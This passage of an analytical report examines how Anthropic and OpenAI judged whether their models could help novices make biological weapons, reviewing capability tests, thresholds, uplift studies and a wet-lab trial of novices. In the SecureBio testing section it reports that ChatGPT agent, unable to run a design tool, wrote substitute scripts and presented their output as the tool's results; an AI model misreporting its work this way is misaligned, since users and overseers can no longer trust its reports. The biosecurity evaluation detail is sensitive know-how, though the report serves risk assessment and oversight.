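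Claude Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on the first task, above the rule-in bar. Anthropic wrote only that the model's higher performance "increases our level of concern". There are two reasons not to treat that score as proof of danger. The model fell short of 80 per cent on the second task, and the scores count a model's best results from five attempts, which an attacker without expertise could not always identify. Anthropic preferred the average to the best attempt on a different biology test in the same card because an attacker could not check the answers. Counting the best attempt guards against underestimating the model, so it is sensible for ruling danger out, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the danger is real.

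Refusals could have lowered the scores, and Anthropic took some steps against this. On the first task, the final models did better than their helpful-only versions, so refusal training does not seem to have hidden much ability. On the second, Claude Sonnet 4 refused part of the work, so Anthropic used a helpful-only version for that part.

The virology troubleshooting test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about practical laboratory problems, and many of the questions include images. Anthropic used the hardest format, in which a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Human experts averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Claude Opus 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse, but all three beat the experts. Anthropic therefore regarded the test as saturated.

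Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The highest score they knew of on this test was 43.8 per cent, by OpenAI's o3, so models still had plenty of room to improve. The disagreement is partly about what the word means. Ho and Berg had in mind that the test could still show whether one model was better than another at virology. But it could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous, because every recent Claude model had scored above the level Anthropic would have considered safe.

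Anthropic had also changed that level. In February, to reach it, a model had to match experts consistently across every subfield, which no individual human expert did. In May, a model only had to match the experts' average. The newer level is more cautious because it is easier for a model to reach.

The weapons knowledge test, by contrast, had a threshold so high that falling below it proves little. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions, and in 2024 three groups answered them: science graduates, people with relevant degrees, and people with relevant doctorates. A model would reach the threshold if it equalled or beat the experts on more than 80 per cent of the questions, which meant at least 27. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat them on 17, which Anthropic called "well below the threshold of concern".

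Yet a model exactly as good as the typical expert should come out ahead on about half the questions, so a score of 17 out of 33 is about what a tie with people who hold doctorates would produce. A novice with access to expert-level answers might already have the significant help that CBRN-3 describes, so the score is weak evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic acknowledged that the marking was also unreliable. It reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on this test as 17 in February and 18 in May.

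Anthropic tested general laboratory skills with four parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4 reached human level on three parts and fell well short on the fourth, which involves reading scientific figures. That shortfall kept it below the threshold, but a weakness in reading figures is poor evidence that a model cannot help a novice. In February Anthropic had called the same test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman criticised the company for using it again in May without mentioning this.

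One test gave a clearer negative result. SecureBio set a design task related to the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and no model completed all of it in any trial, though every model succeeded at some parts.

Deloitte's specialists also questioned the models in long conversations over three days, using both standard and helpful-only versions. They had no numerical threshold and wrote a report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. They found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process but performed poorly in other important parts. In February they had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made critical errors that would have prevented real-world success. Anthropic now wrote that the errors would have prevented success "for many actors", which leaves open that some might have succeeded.

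These results do not show that Claude Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3. The plans it gave novices still contained critical failures, and experts found important gaps in its advice. But the results also gave a developer little basis for arguing that the model was below the threshold. The planning trial's result was near the bar, the model scored above the rule-in level on one task, and several tests could no longer show that any strong model was below the threshold. Anthropic therefore had good reason to refuse to rule out the danger.

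### Why Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4

The decision on Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to defend. Both of its virology scores, 55 and 63.5 per cent, were in the middle zone. Anthropic said it believed the model "remains below our rule-in threshold". That is true, but to clear the model, Anthropic needed a score below the rule-out bar of 50 per cent, or other evidence strong enough to make up for the lack of one.

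The company had other evidence for clearing Claude Sonnet 4. The model's uplift in the planning trial was 1.70, only a little higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.53. Deloitte's experts judged these two models similar and Claude Opus 4 clearly stronger. Both Claude 4 models scored 17 on the weapons knowledge test, so that test cannot explain the different decisions, and the virology troubleshooting test could not clear either model. The clearance therefore depends mainly on the planning trial and the experts' judgement.

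The planning trial supports it only weakly. The Claude Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic described as "likely less capable" than the released model. The released model's uplift was therefore probably higher than 1.70, by an unknown amount. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect the results to change its decision.

Much of the argument also depends on a comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had judged safe enough and which Claude Sonnet 4 only modestly outperformed. This reasoning works only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet was comfortably below the threshold, but in February it too had been in the middle zone, with 69.7 per cent on an earlier version of the virology tasks. That score is not directly comparable with the later ones, since Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4 slightly better on both of the newer tasks. A series of small improvements can carry models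 across a threshold without any single step looking important. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" when it declined to draw strong conclusions from another biology test on which the new models resembled the old one.

Stein-Perlman objected to the other comparison, between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable, but a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. He also complained that the company mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant or which tests determined its decision.

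In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic went further and wrote that Claude Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". That fairly describes the planning trial, if the ± figures are standard deviations, but not the model's score of 63.5 per cent on a test where concern begins at 50. On the published results, Anthropic held Claude Sonnet 4 to a lower standard of proof than Claude Opus 4, although it may well have been right about the model, and its unpublished evidence may be stronger.

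### Whether the decision came before the results

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief scientist, explained the decision to TIME when Claude Opus 4 came out. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo reports him saying that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out", and that when the company was unsure, it wanted to "bias towards caution". In September, Anthropic likewise wrote that improving test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out the danger, and in both accounts the safeguards came after the results.

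According to other company statements, Anthropic made the decision earlier. In February, after testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards" and was already speeding up work on classifiers. It then adopted its plan to protect its next most advanced model as a precaution. In the May announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "proactively decided" on ASL-3 before the release. Earlier that month, while Anthropic was finishing the safeguards, Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was "trying to be proactively prepared".

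The plan alone would be enough to explain why Claude Opus 4, the company's most advanced model, received ASL-3 safeguards and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Anthropic's testing priorities fit this explanation. Anthropic wrote that it had concentrated on ruling out ASL-4, the next level up, for both models and ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4. It did not list ruling out ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a priority. Once the company intended to use the stronger safeguards, it had less reason to spend months on a larger trial that might show they were unnecessary.

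The results still mattered. Anthropic needed them to rule out ASL-4 before the release. If Claude Opus 4 had scored no higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company could have applied the safeguards as a rehearsal, but it would have struggled to claim that it could not rule out a danger it had ruled out for the earlier model in February. And if Claude Sonnet 4 had matched Claude Opus 4 in the planning trial, a plan that covered only the most advanced model would not have justified clearing Sonnet 4.

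Early preparation also changed Anthropic's incentives. Ho and Berg point out that AI developers have a reason to underreport dangerous abilities or test too little for them, because a worrying result brings extra work and delay. With the safeguards nearly ready, a worrying result for Claude Opus 4 would bring much less of both, and Anthropic's staff could admit doubt without postponing the launch. They could not do so for any model that the company had not planned to protect.

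Most plausibly, Anthropic chose ASL-3 as its default after February, and the test results gave it no good reason to change course. Ho and Berg, who largely agreed with the decision, conceded that one could call the process behind it "rather opaque". It matters whether the decision came before the results, because a cannot-rule-out determination depends on the developer's reason for acting. The evidence on Claude Opus 4 was inconclusive enough to justify the safeguards. Only a low score could have shown whether that evidence was also Anthropic's reason for adopting them, because Anthropic would then have had to choose between its plan and its results.

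## The evidence on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI also began preparing before it had results, and said so publicly. In June 2025, a month before ChatGPT agent launched, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, wrote that the company expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI fears its next AI could help build bioweapons* (2025), he expected this of "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model". o3 was one of OpenAI's most advanced models at the time, and the technology site BGR quoted OpenAI as placing it "below the High capability threshold".

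OpenAI had forecast that its models would reach the threshold, and ChatGPT agent was an obvious candidate because it came from the same family as o3. But OpenAI did not cite the forecast as evidence in July. The forecast mattered mainly because it had led OpenAI to prepare by consulting more biosecurity specialists, working out with them how an attacker might use its models, and designing safeguards against those uses.

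OpenAI based the decision on the fact that ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement on models that were "already on the cusp" of High capability. The company wrote that each recent gain might look minor, but together such gains could carry a model across the threshold. Anthropic had cleared Claude Sonnet 4 partly because it was only a little better than a model already judged safe. OpenAI treated the same kind of small step as a reason for caution, which is safer when nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

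### The tests on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI ran four sets of biology questions, using a helpful-only version of the agent where relevant.

| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | None given | Above 20% in all five categories | o3 with browsing also above 20% |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Average of 40% | Above | At least as high |
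| Laboratory protocol troubleshooting, 108 questions | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below both | Lower |
| Tacit knowledge | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two | Also between the two |

Tacit knowledge is know-how people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. ChatGPT agent's clearest gain was in protocol troubleshooting, but it still scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On the virology test, GPT-4o, a much older model, also beat the human average, so a high score there could not distinguish ChatGPT agent from models OpenAI had released without the new safeguards.

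Web browsing made the scores harder to interpret, because a model can score well by finding answers online that it couldn't work out itself. OpenAI had previously reported that o3 scored 43 per cent on the protocol test, just above the median expert, but the figure fell when the company removed more of these contaminated results. However, OpenAI regards all its scores as lower bounds on capability.

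SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also tested Anthropic's models, had eight people examine the helpful-only agent. They found it roughly as capable as o3, but better at tasks that depend on finding and combining many sources. On ten difficult questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the agent had o3's average chance of 15 per cent on each question, it would get four or more right about 5 per cent of the time. The gain was probably real, but SecureBio had chosen questions that favoured an agent with good search tools.

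The agent's other results were uneven. It failed the 15 hard virology questions, as o3 typically does. It did worse than o3 on two further question sets, but the product had apparently changed during that testing and begun to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, so those low scores are poor evidence that the agent was less capable. It did almost perfectly on a coding task in DNA design. When it could not get a biological design tool to run, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

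OpenAI also gave seven biosafety and biosecurity experts three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It performed like a subject expert on knowledge questions but less well on tasks where it had to act. The experts thought it could considerably help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because those people already had laboratory experience and judgement.

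That is a different group from the novices in OpenAI's threshold. The experts thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars. They were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. Their review gives some reason for concern about novices, but it does not come close to showing that the agent could guide a novice through the whole process.

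OpenAI relied on specialists from Signature Science to assess the higher Critical level. They tested whether the model could help design new threats, rated none of its answers as a Critical risk, and found no significant uplift beyond existing resources.

### The novice study

OpenAI ran a study of novices, and the main result was that ChatGPT agent did not have a large effect on their scores. Participants had at least a day to get used to the agent, then took two one-hour quizzes, one with the agent and one without it. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about a different biological threat. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

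| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First threat | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Second threat | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

OpenAI stated clearly, as Anthropic had not, that the figures after the ± sign are 95 per cent confidence intervals. It designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. It then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, which are far from significant.

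Failing to show a large effect is weaker than showing that there was no large effect. The reversed test would check whether the data exclude an effect of at least 0.6. For one-sided tests like these, the reversed p-values are 1 minus the published ones, or about 0.05 for the first quiz and 0.01 for the second. The data therefore count against a large effect, clearly on the second quiz and only just on the first, but they don't rule out a moderate one. A rough reconstruction from the published averages, treating the two groups as independent, puts the effect on the first quiz at about 0.25, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.7.

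Even a much larger study of this design could not have ruled out that the model was dangerous, because participants used a pre-launch version of the product, which OpenAI describes elsewhere in the card as including safety training and early filters. Scores could fail to improve either because the model was weak or because its safeguards worked, so the result does not contradict the High designation. OpenAI reported it under safeguard testing, separately from the capability tests, and called it "some additional reassurance" that novices could not readily get dangerous help from the agent. It also cited the result to argue that people could not build up dangerous knowledge from a series of harmless-looking questions.

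The study is too weak to support the second use. Its participants had one hour, but OpenAI expects a real attacker to need weeks or months, and its experts had singled out persistence as the danger. OpenAI also did not publish a matching trial with the helpful-only model, which would have measured uplift much more directly. For its planning trial, Anthropic had removed Claude's safeguards and given participants up to two days.

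### How Barak and Gu explained the decision

In *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, Nolan (2025) reported how two OpenAI researchers defended the decision. Keren Gu, a safety researcher, closely followed the official wording about the lack of definitive evidence.

Boaz Barak, a member of the technical staff, called the risk "very real". He argued that models may have only repeated what a search engine could find in 2024, but that this was no longer true. He admitted that the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

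Barak reasoned that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. An agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice close to an expert's. The expert review supports him on knowledge but not on skill, since the experts thought novices would still lack the practical ability. OpenAI had not demonstrated that the agent could enable an attack, but Barak's two claims are compatible if "very real" means a risk worth acting on.

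### GPT-5 and organisational readiness

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again reported no definitive evidence of High capability, this time for gpt-5-thinking, but said that the model "remains on the cusp" of it. The main reason given for the safeguards was now to prepare the organisation for future updates that might be more capable.

The reason probably changed because the model had barely improved on o3 in biology. SecureBio ran its question sets ten times on each model and reported these averages:

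| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | – |

The helpful-only version scored about 11 points lower than the standard model on human pathogens and slightly lower on virology, so these tests revealed no hidden strength. On SecureBio's longer tasks, the helpful-only versions of gpt-5-thinking and o3 again performed about equally.

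OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. ChatGPT agent still had the best score on protocol troubleshooting, and o3 still led on tacit knowledge. OpenAI added a test, TroubleshootingBench, of 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves. The company used the 80th-percentile score of 12 experts, 36.4 per cent, as an "indicative threshold". gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one percentage point above o3.

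OpenAI placed o3 below the High threshold in June, but in August it treated gpt-5-thinking as High, even though outside testers found it no stronger than o3. Either OpenAI could have ruled out High capability for gpt-5-thinking too, or it had been too confident about o3. The second seems more likely, because o3 scored nearly twice as high as human experts in virology and OpenAI now described models of that generation as on the cusp of High capability.

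GPT-5 is also an imperfect example of a cannot-rule-out determination, because OpenAI acted mainly to prepare for later versions that concerned it, rather than out of doubt about GPT-5 itself. Both reasons can support the same safeguards, but the need to prepare would justify them even for a model that had passed every test.

### From doubt to a positive finding

By June 2026 OpenAI had found that at least one model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, met one of its capability thresholds. The model is a version of OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.5 trained further for biological research. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that in biological and chemical evaluations the model "met our threshold for High capability" but not the Critical threshold. The card does not repeat the earlier admission about definitive evidence. OpenAI still wrote that it was "treating" the launch as High, as it had for GPT-5.5,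 and the word is as ambiguous here as when Anthropic uses it.

The new finding is about test scores, and the card reports no trial with novices. Some of the tests produced no sign of danger. In one, a model designs DNA sequences, and OpenAI would consider the ability significant if the model beat a free conventional method 80 per cent of the time. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short of that. Meeting a threshold on a set of tests is stronger evidence than OpenAI offered in 2025, but it does not show directly that a beginner could use the model to cause severe harm.

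The next version shows how much the finding can depend on the treatment of refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6 came out on 30 October 2026 and uses the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The two differ in which questions they will answer and who may use them. On a test of biological risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of questions and got 78.3 per cent right, while Astra refused 29.2 per cent and got 63.3 per cent right. Most of that gap probably reflects willingness to answer, since the underlying model is the same.

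GPT-Rosalind-6's raw score on this test fell below 80 per cent, OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, to allow for ability that safety training might hide, and the score rose to 85.0 per cent. With that adjustment, the model passed the High thresholds on three of four tests. OpenAI cautioned that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess a model's capacity to cause biological harm. The adjustment is sensible for ruling danger out, because it assumes the worst about each refusal, but it is too generous to show that the model is dangerous, since the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong.

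In cybersecurity, too, OpenAI went from doubt to a positive finding. It said in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later reported that the model had reached it.

*Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, although employees kept finding problematic answers after the model's release. The summary does not make clear whether this was the formal High designation or an internal rating. If it was the designation, OpenAI did not do the same for GPT-5.5, which it treated as High.

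### Differences from Anthropic's decision

Anthropic and OpenAI applied similar safeguards for similar reasons, but they left outsiders different means of checking them.

| Question | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Did it publish a numerical rule-out bar? | Yes, for some tests | No, only human scores for comparison |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
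| What would reverse the decision? | Further testing that showed the safeguards were unnecessary | No condition stated |
| Did it raise the security of the weights? | Yes, to the ASL-3 standard | It listed controls but named no standard it had met |

The lack of a stated threshold matters most, because nobody outside OpenAI could tell which score would have led it to rule out High capability for ChatGPT agent, or whether any score would have. Nor could they tell whether beating the median expert was alarming or irrelevant. Anthropic's thresholds had serious faults, but critics could find them because the company had published the numbers. OpenAI later published indicative thresholds for some tests, so readers can at least see whether a model scores above or below them.

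Neither company let an outsider make the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group both recommended treating ChatGPT agent as High and found that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with that group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. This wording does not require a review.

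OpenAI's reasoning about readiness also makes reversal harder, because a low score for gpt-5-thinking would not have removed the need to prepare for its successors. Anthropic's stated condition was easier to apply, at least on paper, because it referred to the results of further tests on the model Anthropic had released.

On security, OpenAI described access controls, limits on data leaving its systems, monitoring and dedicated security teams. It said it had "additional security controls" against theft of a helpful-only version, and that its security investment grows with the power of its models. For a model with High capability, the Preparedness Framework requires a High standard of security as well as safeguards against misuse. OpenAI did not state plainly that it had met that standard, or specify what it had changed for this launch. It may have met the standard, but an outsider could not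 check. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI's filters would not prevent misuse if someone stole the weights.

### Outside assessments

The most favourable assessment came from Nikki Teran, a biosecurity consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she praised OpenAI for classifying the system as High without definitive evidence and called such precaution essential for new technologies. She also credited the company with publishing a detailed card and using outside testers. She mainly praised the decision to act and the safeguards, and did not examine whether the capability tests justified the High rating.

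Teran thought the real test would be how the protections worked in practice. She asked how well they would resist attempts to get round them, how OpenAI would vet researchers for less restricted access, and how quickly it would detect malicious users. These questions had become more important because OpenAI could no longer rely on the model being too weak to help such users, and the case for releasing it therefore depended on the safeguards.

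In the launch tests, OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught about 84 per cent of the content it should have flagged in a deliberately difficult set of examples. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. In each of those cases, OpenAI fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was acceptable. The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked broadly against early versions, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial weaknesses, but judged it more resistant than comparable models it had tested. Fixing these faults does not show how many others remain, and OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new general attack after launch.

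A year later, The Decoder summarized Wall Street Journal reporting that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025, and that some had received step-by-step guides that employees thought high school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, and the law did not require it to. The summary does not establish that any guide would have worked or gave people more than they could have found online. But OpenAI had designed its safeguards to withhold detailed, usable help, so if the employees were right, the safeguards should have blocked some of those answers.

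## What evidence could settle the question

Reading a step-by-step guide cannot show whether a beginner could follow it in a laboratory. The OpenAI employees who worried about ChatGPT's answers were judging text, and so were most of the people who tested Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. To find out how much a model helps novices, researchers have to watch novices use it in a laboratory. Few have done so, and the largest trial tested models from mid-2025.

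### Why written tests inform in one direction

A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory problems is unlikely to guide anyone through them, so a low score on a good written test is strong evidence of safety if researchers elicited the model's best performance. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because the user still has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and do the work by hand. Ho and Berg likewise call poor performance a good sign and good performance "highly ambiguous".

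Suppose that 95 per cent of dangerous models would score high on a test, but so would 60 per cent of harmless ones. A developer who initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10 per cent should lower it to about 1.4 per cent after a low score, but raise it only to about 15 per cent after a high one. As models improve, more of the harmless ones score high. Once 95 per cent of them do, a high score leaves the estimate at 10 per cent, and the test is saturated.

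Tests in which people answer with a model's help come closer to the real question, but they still measure only answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, help from models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The study's figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is somewhat higher than the ratio of the two percentages, about 3.4. On one set of long virology tasks, the models gave no advantage, and novices without them scored slightly higher (0.582 against 0.534).

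Novices using a model may also perform worse than the model does alone. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that novices with models averaged 28 per cent on SecureBio's virology test, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used older models.

### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

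In June 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight developers. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not said whether they had run any. Anthropic had published the most, with ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

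Most of the public question sets had saturated quickly. Of the three that developers used most, Ho and Berg found SecureBio's virology test the most informative, because its questions cover practical know-how. They were more doubtful about a popular test in which models look for errors inserted into published procedures, since a real attacker could look up the correct version.

Readers could not check most of the other evaluations, because developers often described a test in a few lines and withheld the marking scheme. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a detailed test of dangerous knowledge could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained every omission. Publishing the range of possible scores, for example, would probably not help anyone build a weapon. Each company also mostly ran its own tests on its own models, so outsiders could not tell how o4-mini would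 have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

The largest gap in the developers' tests was the physical work. People who doubt that language models add much biological risk point to manual skill, which comes from practice, and to the difficulty of getting a working laboratory without attracting attention. The tests barely measured either obstacle. Ho and Berg took both objections seriously but did not find them decisive. They noted that many people already have access to laboratories, and that expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles.

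Ho and Berg concluded that the existing evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are consistent because such limited tests can neither establish the danger nor rule it out. They called for harder evaluations and suggested regular laboratory studies, perhaps every six months.

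### The laboratory trials

Anthropic had already run a small pilot in 2024, in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. The company took this as a hint that a lack of hands-on experience may stop fewer people than many experts suppose. The pilot is very weak evidence about uplift, because a model can hardly improve the results of people who are already succeeding without it.

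Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran the trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The two funders each had a representative on the advisory board and commented on the design, but had no authority over it.

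The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 76 had the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the frontier models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The trial began a month after the launch of Claude Opus 4, so that model was probably included.

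Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The preregistered main outcome was finishing all three core tasks.

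| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Core tasks, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, or to any single task when the researchers counted everyone. There were some signs that the models helped. People with models finished the cell culture task about six days earlier than people without them. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of them, all except the last step of the DNA assembly task.

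So few people finished the core tasks that the team added an unplanned analysis. The team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people, and estimated that the AI models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. It put the probability that they helped at all at 85.5 per cent. This analysis uses much more of the data than the main result, but the researchers chose the method after the trial, so the estimate deserves less weight than the same result from a planned analysis.

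### Why the null result does not rule uplift out

To rule out uplift, a study must reverse the usual null hypothesis and reject the claim that uplift is at or above some margin. The trial does not rule out a doubling, because the interval for its main outcome extends to 2.62. If this result is the only evidence, there is roughly an 8 per cent chance that the models at least doubled the success rate.

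Anthropic's own limit for a real-world trial was an uplift of 2.8. Whether this trial rules out that much uplift depends on the formula used to calculate the interval. The published interval ends just below the limit, while a common approximation gives 0.22 to 2.83 for the same counts, which just includes it. A conclusion about safety should not depend on the choice of formula. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

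The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than its designers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

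At a 6.6 per cent success rate, a trial would need about 360 people per group, nearly five times as many as the trial had, for an 80 per cent chance of excluding a doubling if the models have no effect. This assumes a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. With n people per group, the variance of the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' success rates is about 2 × (0.934 ÷ 0.066) ÷ n, or 28.3 ÷ n. The logarithm of 2, which is 0.693, must be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors above zero, so the standard error can be at most 0.279, which gives the figure of about 360.

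If the models help a little, the trial has to be even larger, because the true value is closer to the margin. The table gives the number of people per group needed to exclude a doubling under the same assumptions. These sample sizes do not come from Hong and colleagues but from a separate calculation.

| Success rate with internet only | Models have no effect | Models raise success 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|
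| 6.6% | 360 | 1,170 |
| 20% | 100 | 320 |

The 360 becomes about 460 at the stricter 2.5 per cent level, which corresponds to a two-sided 95 per cent interval. Researchers could need far fewer participants if they chose easier tasks or allowed more time. But a ratio loses its meaning if the task is too easy. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so no model could have doubled that group's success rate.

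The same data are more reassuring in percentage points. They exclude a gain of more than about 7 points in the share of novices who finish the core tasks, which is useful because many experts had expected more. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), biosecurity experts and virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median forecast of 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. The trial rules out a gain of that size, 15 points, but not a rise from 6 to 12 per cent, which would still double the number of successful novices.

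### Whether hands-on skill was the obstacle

The reason the models helped novices so little matters for predicting how much newer ones will help. A more accurate model could help much more if the novices failed because the advice was wrong, but better advice would change little if they failed because they lacked hands-on skill.

Some of the evidence suggests that manual skill is a limiting factor. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Over the weeks, participants who had models also lost confidence in them, while those without became more confident that models would have helped. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues that most of the difficult stages are physical, and that a plan with seven stages, each with an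 even chance of working, succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time.

By Olvera's arithmetic, small improvements at every stage also compound. If a model raised the chance of success at each of the seven stages from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8 to 2.8 per cent, or about 3.6 times as high. Most attempts would still fail. Olvera expects models to help with only some of the stages, which would make the increase smaller. Her conclusion therefore depends on how much they help at each physical stage.

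Other evidence points to bad advice from the models. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that they often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND later went through the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how much the wrong answers had mattered. They concentrated on one part of the DNA assembly task, choosing the right materials and method, which participants could do entirely on a computer.

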